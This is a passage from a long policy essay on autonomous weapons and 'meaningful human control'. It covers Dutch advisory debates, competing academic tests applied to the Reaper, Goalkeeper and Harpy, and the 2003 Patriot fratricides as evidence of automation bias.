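The council considered a moratorium neither useful nor feasible. Existing law already forbade unlawful attacks, and people would continue to control the targeting process. Much of the technology came from civilian companies, so an inspector who found navigation or image-recognition software could not tell whether it was intended for a weapon. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can look for plutonium or uranium. States had also not agreed on a definition, so the council asked what a moratorium would cover.

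Stuart Russell, a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, had been more optimistic in Geneva. He called the definition of autonomy straightforward and thought experts could examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. Such an inspection might work for a finished weapon, but it would not reveal a software update that a government added later, which was closer to the council's worry. The council was open to changing its view and suggested a review after five years.

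### PAX and the Dutch government

PAX welcomed the attention to human control but accused the council of leaving a loophole in its concept of the loop. If programming a weapon and approving its launch were enough, it argued, people would exercise their control too early to have any over the selection of targets. PAX also thought the council had avoided the problem by reserving the term "fully autonomous" for machines that might never exist.

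PAX's deeper objection was moral. It argued that handing machines the decision to kill also meant handing over morality, and that this damaged the dignity of the soldiers, the society they fought for and the people they attacked. PAX would have kept the decision with people even if machines could obey the law of war.

PAX also complained that the council was in no hurry. It could not understand why the council had set aside the open letter's warning that autonomous weapons were only years away. However, the two forecasts were partly about different things. The signatories meant weapons that select and attack targets, and the council accepted that a few of those already existed. The council thought that machines that set their own military objectives were decades away.

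The Dutch government sided with the council in March 2016. In May ministers answered questions from members of parliament, and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published the answers in *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016). The ministers said a person did not have to be in control at the moment of selection and attack, because weapons that selected their own targets were already in use. They said that stage could in principle be autonomous if people had enough control before and after it, and that people did not have to be able to intervene once they had launched the weapon.

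Members also raised PAX's objection that, in a fast-moving war, criteria programmed in advance may soon be out of date. The ministers replied that the commander has to consider this beforehand and not use the weapon if circumstances might change too much. They accepted that this meant such a weapon could be lawful in very few situations with the technology of the time. They could not say exactly where control ended, because every situation was different.

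In one answer, the ministers said that a weapon that attacks several times is essentially no different from several weapons that attack once each, and that every attack needs meaningful human control. This brought them closer to their critics, since it resembles Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. But if nobody can intervene after launch, the commander has to judge all the attacks in advance. The ministers did not explain how anyone could do that for a weapon that searches for many hours.

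PAX's distrust of legal reviews had some basis too. The ministers confirmed that mines and cluster munitions had passed such reviews before being banned. They said the weapons had not been illegal at the time, and that a review only determines whether a weapon can be used lawfully.

The government rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance but considered a moratorium on them unfeasible for the time being. It gave up little by rejecting them, because it was unlikely that any state would want a weapon that fit the council's definition.

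### The council changes its advice in 2021

PAX had said that waiting five years for a review was far too passive. The Advisory Council on International Affairs issued its update after six years, in December 2021. It urged the government to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of semi-autonomous ones. It also reported that the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were developing autonomous weapons.

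In 2015 the council had cited lack of support as a reason against a moratorium. By 2021 it thought international agreement had become less likely, yet it recommended a ban. It could do so partly because it saw the ban as spelling out existing law, under which a machine that cannot apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution may not choose targets alone. The council also wanted the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous weapons, with more detailed rules on human control at every stage from design to use.

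The council had also changed its terms, which makes the shift harder to measure. It now called a weapon semi-autonomous if people kept some meaningful control over it, a looser test than the American one, and fully autonomous if it selected and attacked specific targets "without human involvement". Whether the second definition covers the Harpy depends on whether setting its search area counts as involvement. The council and PAX had disagreed over much the same question in 2015.

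On accountability, the council suggested that states might accept strict liability. A state would then be liable for damage caused by a technical failure of its weapon, even if it had tested the weapon properly and nobody was at fault. This would help in the cases that the 2015 reasoning addressed least well, where a commander acted carefully and the weapon still malfunctioned.

### Did the drones give rise to the concern?

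Judging by the dates, the drone war in Afghanistan seems unlikely to have produced the concern of 2015. Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control" two years earlier, when crewed aircraft still released most of the weapons in Afghanistan. Reuters did not publish the 56 per cent figure until April 2016. The Haymaker documents came out after the Geneva meeting and the open letter, and three days after the Dutch lawyers adopted their report. Even specialists paid little attention to these strikes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who studies drones, told Reuters that Afghanistan was "really a blind spot" because activists and investigators had concentrated on covert strikes in places like Pakistan and Yemen.

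The documented links between the two debates concern armed drones in general, or drones in countries other than Afghanistan. Heyns's 2013 report contains the clearest statement of the view that drones were a step towards machines deciding to kill. The 2011 British doctrine note had already described the technical side of such a step.

In the Netherlands, the link between armed drones and autonomous weapons was partly legal. In July 2013 the committee of lawyers advised on armed drones and added that the same law applied to any weapon, autonomous or not. When ministers requested the 2015 report, they asked whether the debate on autonomous weapons was a reason to change that position.

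PAX also drew on the argument about drones. It found it odd, given the discussion of armed drones at the time, that the council said so little about autonomous weapons spreading to other countries and to armed groups. It quoted Frans Timmermans, a former foreign minister, who had complained in a 2012 newspaper interview that armies first use new weapons and only then ask which rules apply. The interview's headline was about his struggle with the use of drones. In 2016 members of the Socialist Party asked ministers how accountability for autonomous weapons would compare with accountability for American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan, where victims had hardly any means of redress. The ministers replied that accountability would be the same as for any other weapon and did not discuss the drones.

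It is reasonable to infer that the Afghan strikes in particular alarmed people about autonomous weapons, since American crews had used armed drones longest in Afghanistan, but neither the open letter nor PAX's reply mentions the country. Pakistan may have supported a ban because American drones had been attacking targets on its territory since 2004, but this too is an inference.

The war in Afghanistan was also an unlikely setting for moving on to autonomous weapons. The council expected them to have only a limited role where fighters did not distinguish themselves from civilians and armies needed the population's support, and both conditions applied there. The strikes in Afghanistan were more useful as evidence about the value of human approval, and Holder used the Uruzgan files for that purpose.

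## 2015 to 2026: proposed tests of when human control is meaningful

People approved the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes without knowing whom they were killing, so a useful test of human control has to cover more than whether someone approved the strike. From 2015, lawyers, philosophers, engineers and people with military experience proposed such tests. Their tests differ mostly in how much a person must know and how long before the strike that person may decide.

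### Informed decisions about lawful attacks

The three components that the Dutch council adopted come from *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In short, the people using a weapon must make informed decisions, they must know enough to act lawfully, and the weapon must be tested and its operators trained.

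Horowitz and Scharre derived these conditions from how armed forces already fought. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. A fighter pilot may have to rely on instruments alone, and the crew of an automatic defensive gun do not approve each shot. In all these cases, people understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre therefore counted a missile as under control even if nobody could call it back after launch, provided its users know how it behaves and where it fails.

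Horowitz and Scharre were arguing partly against ICRAC, which had proposed stricter standards at the Geneva meeting of May 2014. Those standards require the commander to know everything relevant about the place under attack, which ICRAC called "full contextual and situational awareness", and to have the means of reacting if anything there changes. The commander must also take an active mental part in the attack, with time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what else the attack might harm. There must also be a quick way to call the attack off. Horowitz and Scharre replied, as the Dutch council later did, that people have always used weapons they could not call back. They argued that a standard soldiers have almost never met cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons.

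They also noticed that people supported meaningful human control for two different reasons. Some see it as a way of designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law, which is the same whether a soldier strikes directly or launches a machine that finds its own target. Others see it as an additional rule, equal in rank to distinction and proportionality, so a weapon could satisfy all the existing rules and still be illegal. Peter Asaro of ICRAC thinks the law has always contained this rule, and that nobody needed to state it while every use of force required direct human control.

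Only those who want a further rule requiring a human decision would have to reject a weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than human soldiers do, because the weapon would still lack that decision however well it performed in tests.

Without choosing between these positions, Horowitz and Scharre asked what problems would remain if a weapon could obey the law. They found three in the literature. First, there might be nobody to hold accountable for a malfunction. Second, weighing civilian lives might be a task only for moral agents, even if a machine could do it lawfully. Third, a faulty autonomous weapon might hit many wrong targets before anyone stopped it, whereas most weapons can go wrong only once.

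Horowitz and Scharre rejected in advance any definition that would outlaw weapons already used without controversy, so existing weapons are almost certain to pass their test. That is sensible for anyone who wants states to agree, but it assumes that current practice includes enough control. In Uruzgan, trained people using well-tested equipment made conscious decisions, and investigators found no breach of the law. That strike might therefore have passed a test that requires only enough information to act lawfully.

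Unlike Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre also left open who has to exercise the control. It could be the senior commander who writes the rules of engagement, the officer who orders a particular attack, or the designer.

### Control over each attack

In April 2016 Article 36 gave the diplomats in Geneva a new list of the elements of human control. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, also wrote a longer version with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State universities (Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Both papers have the same four elements:

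- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as people expect, seldom fails, fails without causing a catastrophe, and makes sense to the people who use it in practice.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology, and the place where they will use it.
- A person judges and acts while that information is still current, and there is some means of intervening in time.
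- People answer for the result, including those who built the weapon and those who supplied the information.

Article 36 says predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. A sensor that reliably picks out hot engines will give predictable results in an empty desert but unpredictable ones on a busy road. Article 36 derived from this a general rule that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger search area or a longer search means less control, because people and vehicles move into the area unexpectedly and the commander's purpose may change after launch. A large patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small town.

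The legal argument starts from the claim that only people can apply the law. A machine that fires at a certain heat pattern is carrying out a process, and a person has to judge whether starting that process is lawful. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. This gave Article 36 a further legal ground for its earlier demand that a person judge each attack separately. Roff and Moyes add that this judgment belongs at the tactical level, close to the fighting, so a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough.

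Article 36 feared that the use of autonomous weapons would gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single legal judgment covered many separate strikes. National weapons reviews might not prevent this, because the reviewers would be using the broader meaning themselves.

Roff and Moyes admit that it may be hard to specify how much of each element is sufficient. The difficulty in Article 36's 2013 wording therefore remains. If a group of enemy vehicles spreads out, a negotiator cannot determine from either the law or the four elements how many square kilometres are too many for a single attack.

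Roff and Moyes's element of timely intervention is also weaker than it sounds. They allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A circuit that shuts a gun down by itself would then satisfy part of a test of human control. They could reply that a person designed the circuit, but people design the rest of the weapon too, so by that reasoning every autonomous weapon would be under some human control.

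A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog that followed a 2018 conference in Melbourne takes this reasoning much further, though it does not represent the organisation's position. Its author argues that a weapon's software is itself a means of human control because people write it. Choosing an autonomous weapon means choosing a decision process that people defined earlier over a decision they make live. In this view, control is meaningful if the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not anyone is in or on the loop.

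A reader objected that programmers can hardly control what a weapon learns after they have finished. The author answered that developers would have to limit and verify what the weapon could learn, but left open whether each newly learned behaviour would need its own legal review. Article 36 agrees with the author that the machine decides nothing, but draws the opposite conclusion because a programmer working years earlier cannot judge the circumstances of a particular attack.

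### Accountability gaps

The fourth element assumes that someone can fairly be held responsible for what a weapon does. Some philosophers doubted this well before Article 36 coined its phrase. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that perhaps nobody is responsible for the actions of a learning machine, because neither its maker nor its user can predict them. Robert Sparrow, who later helped to found ICRAC, applied the problem to weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. His argument starts from the principle that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths. He thought that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy's lives as worthless.

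- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly, and they cannot foresee every choice of a machine that learns from experience.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target. The more the machine really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- The machine cannot take the blame either, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

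Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people cannot be sure what they will attack or why. A Harpy hardly fits this description, since its users know exactly why it will attack, even though they don't know which radar it will attack.

The philosopher Susanne Burri replies, much as the Dutch council does, that a commander who sends out such a weapon in unsuitable conditions is to blame. Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, says a commander controls an outcome if giving a certain order would bring it about, and withholding the order would prevent it, in all relevantly similar situations. This definition works well for a weapon on a quiet stretch of sea. In a crowded battle, commanders may be unable to tell whether the situation resembles the ones they know, which brings back much of Sparrow's problem.

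Criminal law makes the problem worse because everyone from the engineer to the officer could plead that their part was small or that the weapon's behaviour was unforeseeable, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019). This could widen the gap at the International Criminal Court that the Dutch council had acknowledged. Roff suggested comparing the weapons instead with the marine mammals that navies train to find mines and divers. A handler who trains or looks after such an animal badly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, even without intending any harm.

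The hardest case for both sides is an officer who has studied the test results, chosen an empty area and followed every rule, but whose weapon still destroys a bus. On Burri's reasoning, the officer did nothing wrong, and the deaths resemble those caused by a missile with a broken fin. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if the machine's choice resembles a soldier's crime more than a mechanical failure. That was hard to believe of the simple weapons of 2015, but it becomes more plausible as weapons' choices come to depend on training that nobody can fully explain.

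### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to close this gap with a theory of control adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of moral responsibility. The theory has two conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain this with a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature, regardless of humidity. Similarly, a weapon that attacks every military radar it detects tracks radar signals. If its users have reason to spare a school beside the radar and the weapon attacks anyway, it does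 not track that reason.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do, what its effects may be and why they matter morally. People can be responsible for something they could not control at the time, if they were responsible for getting into that position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is responsible for choosing to drink and then drive. A commander who cannot stop a weapon after launch may likewise be responsible for launching it.

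This kind of control requires the system's behaviour to vary with people's reasons, whether or not anyone is steering. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts it with the engineer's idea of control, in which a controller causes what the machine does. A person can also be present and add very little control. Operators often have incomplete information, too little time, and a display that favours one answer, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023). *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale beyond human abilities.

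Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who include van den Hoven, derived four properties that engineers could design for. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to weapons.

1. The designers state where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and build it to stay within those limits.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver and a car that each assume the other is in charge do not.
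3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. Records connect each action of the machine with the people whose decisions led to it, and those people knew at the time that they were responsible.

The third property applies fairly well to what went wrong in Uruzgan. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and so had more authority than ability, even though no machine selected the target.

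The theory cannot settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the tracking condition is not morally neutral, and that people who accept it may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. A commander may think that destroying an air-defence radar justifies some risk to the houses nearby, and the people living in them may disagree. Under the theory, their dispute about control becomes a dispute about morality. A weapon that nobody can stop could also count as being under meaningful human control, if it responded to the right reasons and someone understood it well enough. Campaigners who want a person to make each decision would get much less from the theory than they hoped.

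### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, thought the search for one formula was a mistake. In 2019 they called meaningful human control "little more than an empty box", because states had welcomed the phrase without agreeing on its content. They wanted human control to stop a malfunction from killing civilians, ensure that someone is legally responsible, and keep decisions about people's lives with moral agents. How much control this takes depends on the weapon and its use. They distinguished five levels of control, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey.

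| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can stop the attack |
| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission at activation, then nothing more |

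Levels 1 and 2 would be the general rule, and a state could use a lower degree of control only under an exception that other states had accepted. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to write the exceptions as if-then rules based on the weapon's mission, surroundings and abilities. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming rockets, supervision at level 4 may be enough. If planners chose the target beforehand, level 3 may be enough, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They also required at least level 3 for a sentry gun that fires at people in a closed zone, so that someone can check whether the person is surrendering. A weapon that can search for long periods, learn or act in a swarm would need control closer to levels 1 and 2.

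There is some evidence that armed forces made similar distinctions. The Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile originally found its targets only by searching an area on its own. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, where the war was fought among civilians, so in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a version that a crew could guide onto a chosen target with a laser. On this scale, the change moved the missile from level 5 to level 1.

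The levels describe who does each task, but not how well they do it. The Uruzgan attack, for example, was at level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also called for training and for software that people can understand. The software would have to present its data in a form the operator understands and give reasons for each target it proposed. They conceded that the most capable programs of the time, which used deep neural networks, could not do this well. At levels 2 and 3, human control also depends on whether people really question what the software proposes, which experimenters have tested.

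The exceptions are also a practical weakness. States cannot agree on a definition, and they would have to negotiate an exception for each kind of weapon. Until they exempted defensive naval guns, a navy that switched them to automatic would be breaking the general rule.

### Control before the mission

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, criticised most of these proposals for imagining one operator and one weapon in her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*. In an air strike planned in advance, the pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may never see the target building, which other people have chosen. Considered alone, that pilot often lacks meaningful control, even though the weapon is not autonomous. Ekelhof therefore located control in the targeting process, where many people share it.

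Her argument gives the Dutch council's wider loop a firmer basis in military practice, but it has the same limit. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning may provide enough control over targets that people have identified and mapped in advance, but they think it does little for targets that appear during a mission. A state must still protect civilians while the weapon is searching, but its people can no longer influence what happens. Sharing control also lets each person assume that somebody else has checked. Horowitz and Scharre warned that people who rely on others must not trust them blindly, but no rule about the process can guarantee that they won't.

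Cummings, the former Navy pilot who wrote the essay in Technology and Society, agreed that the most meaningful decision comes early. She cited two failures as evidence. In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had used faulty maps and the reviewers missed the mistake. In April 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know.

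The bombs in Belgrade worked properly, and it was easy to trace who had approved the wrong building as a target. Over Iraq, people had direct control until the last moment, yet one investigation counted 130 human errors. Cummings concluded that a stressed pilot with seconds to decide is poorly placed to exercise meaningful control.

She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, in two layers. A senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The weapon's makers and buyers then have to prove in objective tests that it identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, including when it faces unexpected events and hackers. She thought the Tomahawk already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped buildings. In 2019 no weapon that relied on machine learning came close to meeting it, and she showed how such software misidentified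 a school bus once it lay on its side. She believed armed forces would be obliged to use any machine that did pass. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability.

Certification can be checked before anyone is killed. But Cummings acknowledged that engineers did not know how to predict when image-recognition software would fail, so they could not yet carry out the most important tests. A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers can also make worse errors. One that misidentified two targets in a hundred would look better than soldiers who misidentified five, but its two might be school buses that any soldier would have recognised. People who consider human control a moral requirement in its own right would reject even a machine that made no mistakes.

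### Command instead of control

The newest proposal replaces the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who work at Australian universities and the research organisation RAND Australia, propose treating autonomous machines somewhat like junior officers. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who modelled her version on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. They model theirs on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and leave them to work out how.

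Hepworth and colleagues argue that human control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and that it wastes the speed that armed forces buy autonomous machines for. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command. They deny that an accountability gap exists, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment.

Part of this criticism applies to only some of the proposals. The critics define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and say that it "assumes low-level machine autonomy". That is true of ICRAC's standards, but Horowitz and Scharre and the Dutch council never required anyone to be able to intervene after launch. The critics also report that Ekelhof and a Swedish researcher, Eklund, found four common elements in existing definitions: trained and informed users, a real chance to intervene, thorough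 testing, and accountability. The critics' own proposal keeps most of these but loosens the requirement for a chance to intervene.

They illustrate it with an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's report does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

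Hepworth and colleagues present this as sound initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But a weapon that exceeded its limits because the link had failed might attack a place its commander had never considered, and approval afterwards would not help the people there. By contrast, the US Department of Defense's 2012 rule barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from picking new targets if the link failed. The comparison with junior officers is also incomplete, because an officer who exceeds orders can face a court martial and a machine cannot. Tracing the chain of decisions to whoever sent the machine does not establish who should answer when it departs from its instructions.

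The proposal also depends on technology that does not yet exist. The machine has to understand the commander's intent, and the authors concede that researchers have not yet defined machine understanding, let alone measured it.

### A Reaper, a Goalkeeper and a Harpy

The comparison below shows how the tests differ when applied to three real weapons. A Reaper crew fires at two men digging beside a road, a Goalkeeper on a frigate in the open sea shoots at an incoming missile, and a newer version of the Harpy searches a region for enemy radars for up to nine hours. Few of these authors discussed all three weapons, so most of the verdicts are inferences from their criteria.

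| Test | Reaper strike | Goalkeeper engagement | Harpy launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Fails if "full" awareness means full; otherwise passes until the last seconds | Fails: no time to think about each target | Fails: no view of the target and no way to abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the people involved know enough to judge it lawful | Passes: trained crews know what it will fire at | Passes only if the commander knows the whole search area well enough |
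| Article 36, Roff and Moyes | Passes if the information is accurate and current | Probably passes: short, local and predictable | Probably fails: information ages and nobody can intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Depends on whether people act on signs that the men are civilians | Passes where nothing else flies like a missile | Fails near civilians: it responds only to radar signals |
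| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes at level 1, if the crew have proper training and information | Passes at level 4, once states accept the exception | Fails: it works at level 5 and searches for hours |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the work of staff and analysts, not only the crew | Passes if the rules for its use are sound | Can pass: people fix the type of target, area and time |
| Cummings | Doubtful: people identify the men under pressure, and nobody certifies how well they do it | Passes if tests show that it outperforms people | Doubtful: it may recognise radars well but cannot react to civilians |
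| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes: the crew are human subordinates | Unclear: it keeps to its limits but cannot interpret an intent | Unclear, for the same reason, and it cannot consult anyone |

The tests' results for the Reaper depend on whether they examine the quality of the decision or only who makes it. The Reaper is at level 1, the top of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, because a person selects the target and fires. The tests based on information can't be applied until someone establishes what the crew and the commander knew about the two men. If the men were farmers clearing a ditch and nobody had tried to find out, the strike would fail Article 36's test despite being at level 1.

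By contrast, most of the tests accept the Goalkeeper, although nobody selects the individual missiles it fires at and its crew may be unable to prevent a mistaken shot. The crew can know almost everything that matters before they switch it on, since the gun fires at one kind of object, close to the ship, for a short time. ICRAC's standards exclude it because they require deliberation about each target. The other verdicts depend on the frigate being on the open sea. If the frigate lay in a harbour under the approach to an airport, the crew could no longer assume that anything flying towards them was hostile.

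The tests' results differ most for the Harpy. It destroys itself when it hits a radar, so it carries out only one attack and does not raise Article 36's fear of a machine that moves from one attack to the next. Its users understand it well, but they lack current knowledge of the place it will hit. Suppose a commander has checked every radar site in the area and found no civilians, but in any one hour there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians will stop beside the radar the Harpy eventually finds. The chance that the commander's information is wrong is 2 per cent after one hour and, if the hours are independent, about 17 per cent after nine.

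Under Horowitz and Scharre's test or Ekelhof's, the commander could solve this problem by choosing a smaller area, a shorter search or a region without civilians. Article 36 would probably also accept some of these launches, such as a half-hour search over a single air-defence base that someone had just examined. ICRAC would accept none of them, because nobody could call the weapon back during the search.

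## What tests and accidents show about people who approve machine recommendations

Under several of the proposed tests of human control, a weapon's software may suggest a target as long as a person approves it. That protects civilians only if the person refuses in the right cases. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Air defence crews have worked with targets picked out by computers for decades, so their accidents show how well human approval works in combat. More recently, experimenters have measured this in simulated strikes.

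### A British Tornado, 22 March 2003

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with guided missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard.

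The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado matched these criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

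The missing reply was also one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile. The crew therefore had two signs of danger, the symbol and the missing reply, but the missing reply had helped to produce the symbol. They had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

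According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be counted from different moments, since a radar can follow an object for some time before the computer classifies it as a threat. The inquiry found that the aircraft would probably have been saved if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

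American investigators found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### A second look that failed

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another human check before a Patriot fired. Batteries could leave the computer in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing would fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human causes of the accidents.

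On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

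The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. It found that one battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery made it too. The matching reports made all three more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary may have treated the order to ready the launchers as an order to fire. If not, the two accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to fire.

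The extra check failed in both accounts. In Hawley's, the officer did not know or did not remember what the machine would do next. In Central Command's, people treated each other's reports as confirmation, although all the reports came from Patriot radars. If the same interference misled both batteries, the second report was not independent evidence.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

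### Why trusting the computer seemed reasonable

The Defense Science Board (2005) reports that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But the crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, which accounted for 18 per cent of the 11 engagements.

A system can be very accurate and still produce many false alarms if real threats are rare. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer correctly recognised 99.99 per cent of them as harmless. It would have mistaken about four for missiles. With the nine real missiles, there would have been about 13 alarms, almost a third of them false. An operator who had heard only the 99.99 per cent figure would expect nearly every alarm to be genuine.

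The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

Patriot had misclassified aircraft in earlier tests, but Hawley found that the crews' training left this out. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system.

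For about 20 years, American air defence systems had been required to have "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

### From operator to supervisor

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for the same problem in other air defence systems. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 systems from around the world and examined four types involved in disasters. The disasters were the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020.

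They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision as computers took over more tasks. A supervisor usually has less to do but must notice the rare mistake, understand it and step in within seconds. Bode and Watts call such roles "minimal but impossibly complex". The American general who asked for the Patriot study had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

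Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and abort the attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions very well. Their training had not focused on false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture, and they had learned to trust the system.

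Bode and Watts challenge the favourable verdict that defensive guns such as the Goalkeeper receive under most tests of human control. They accept that armed forces use air defence systems within set limits and in controlled surroundings, but argue that those limits do not make up for a weak human role at the moment of attack. They also argue that by accepting such systems for decades, states have quietly lowered the standard for all weapons. The first claim fits the Patriot evidence, but the second is harder to establish because states may tolerate automatic defence against missiles without accepting automatic attacks on people.

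These accidents cannot show how often human approval works, because investigators study the cases in which crews fired at the wrong object, not those in which crews recognized a false alarm and held fire. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft Patriot operators spared in 2003 by distrusting a symbol on their displays. In an experiment, researchers can count both the false alarms people act on and the ones they catch.

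### A robot that disagreed at random

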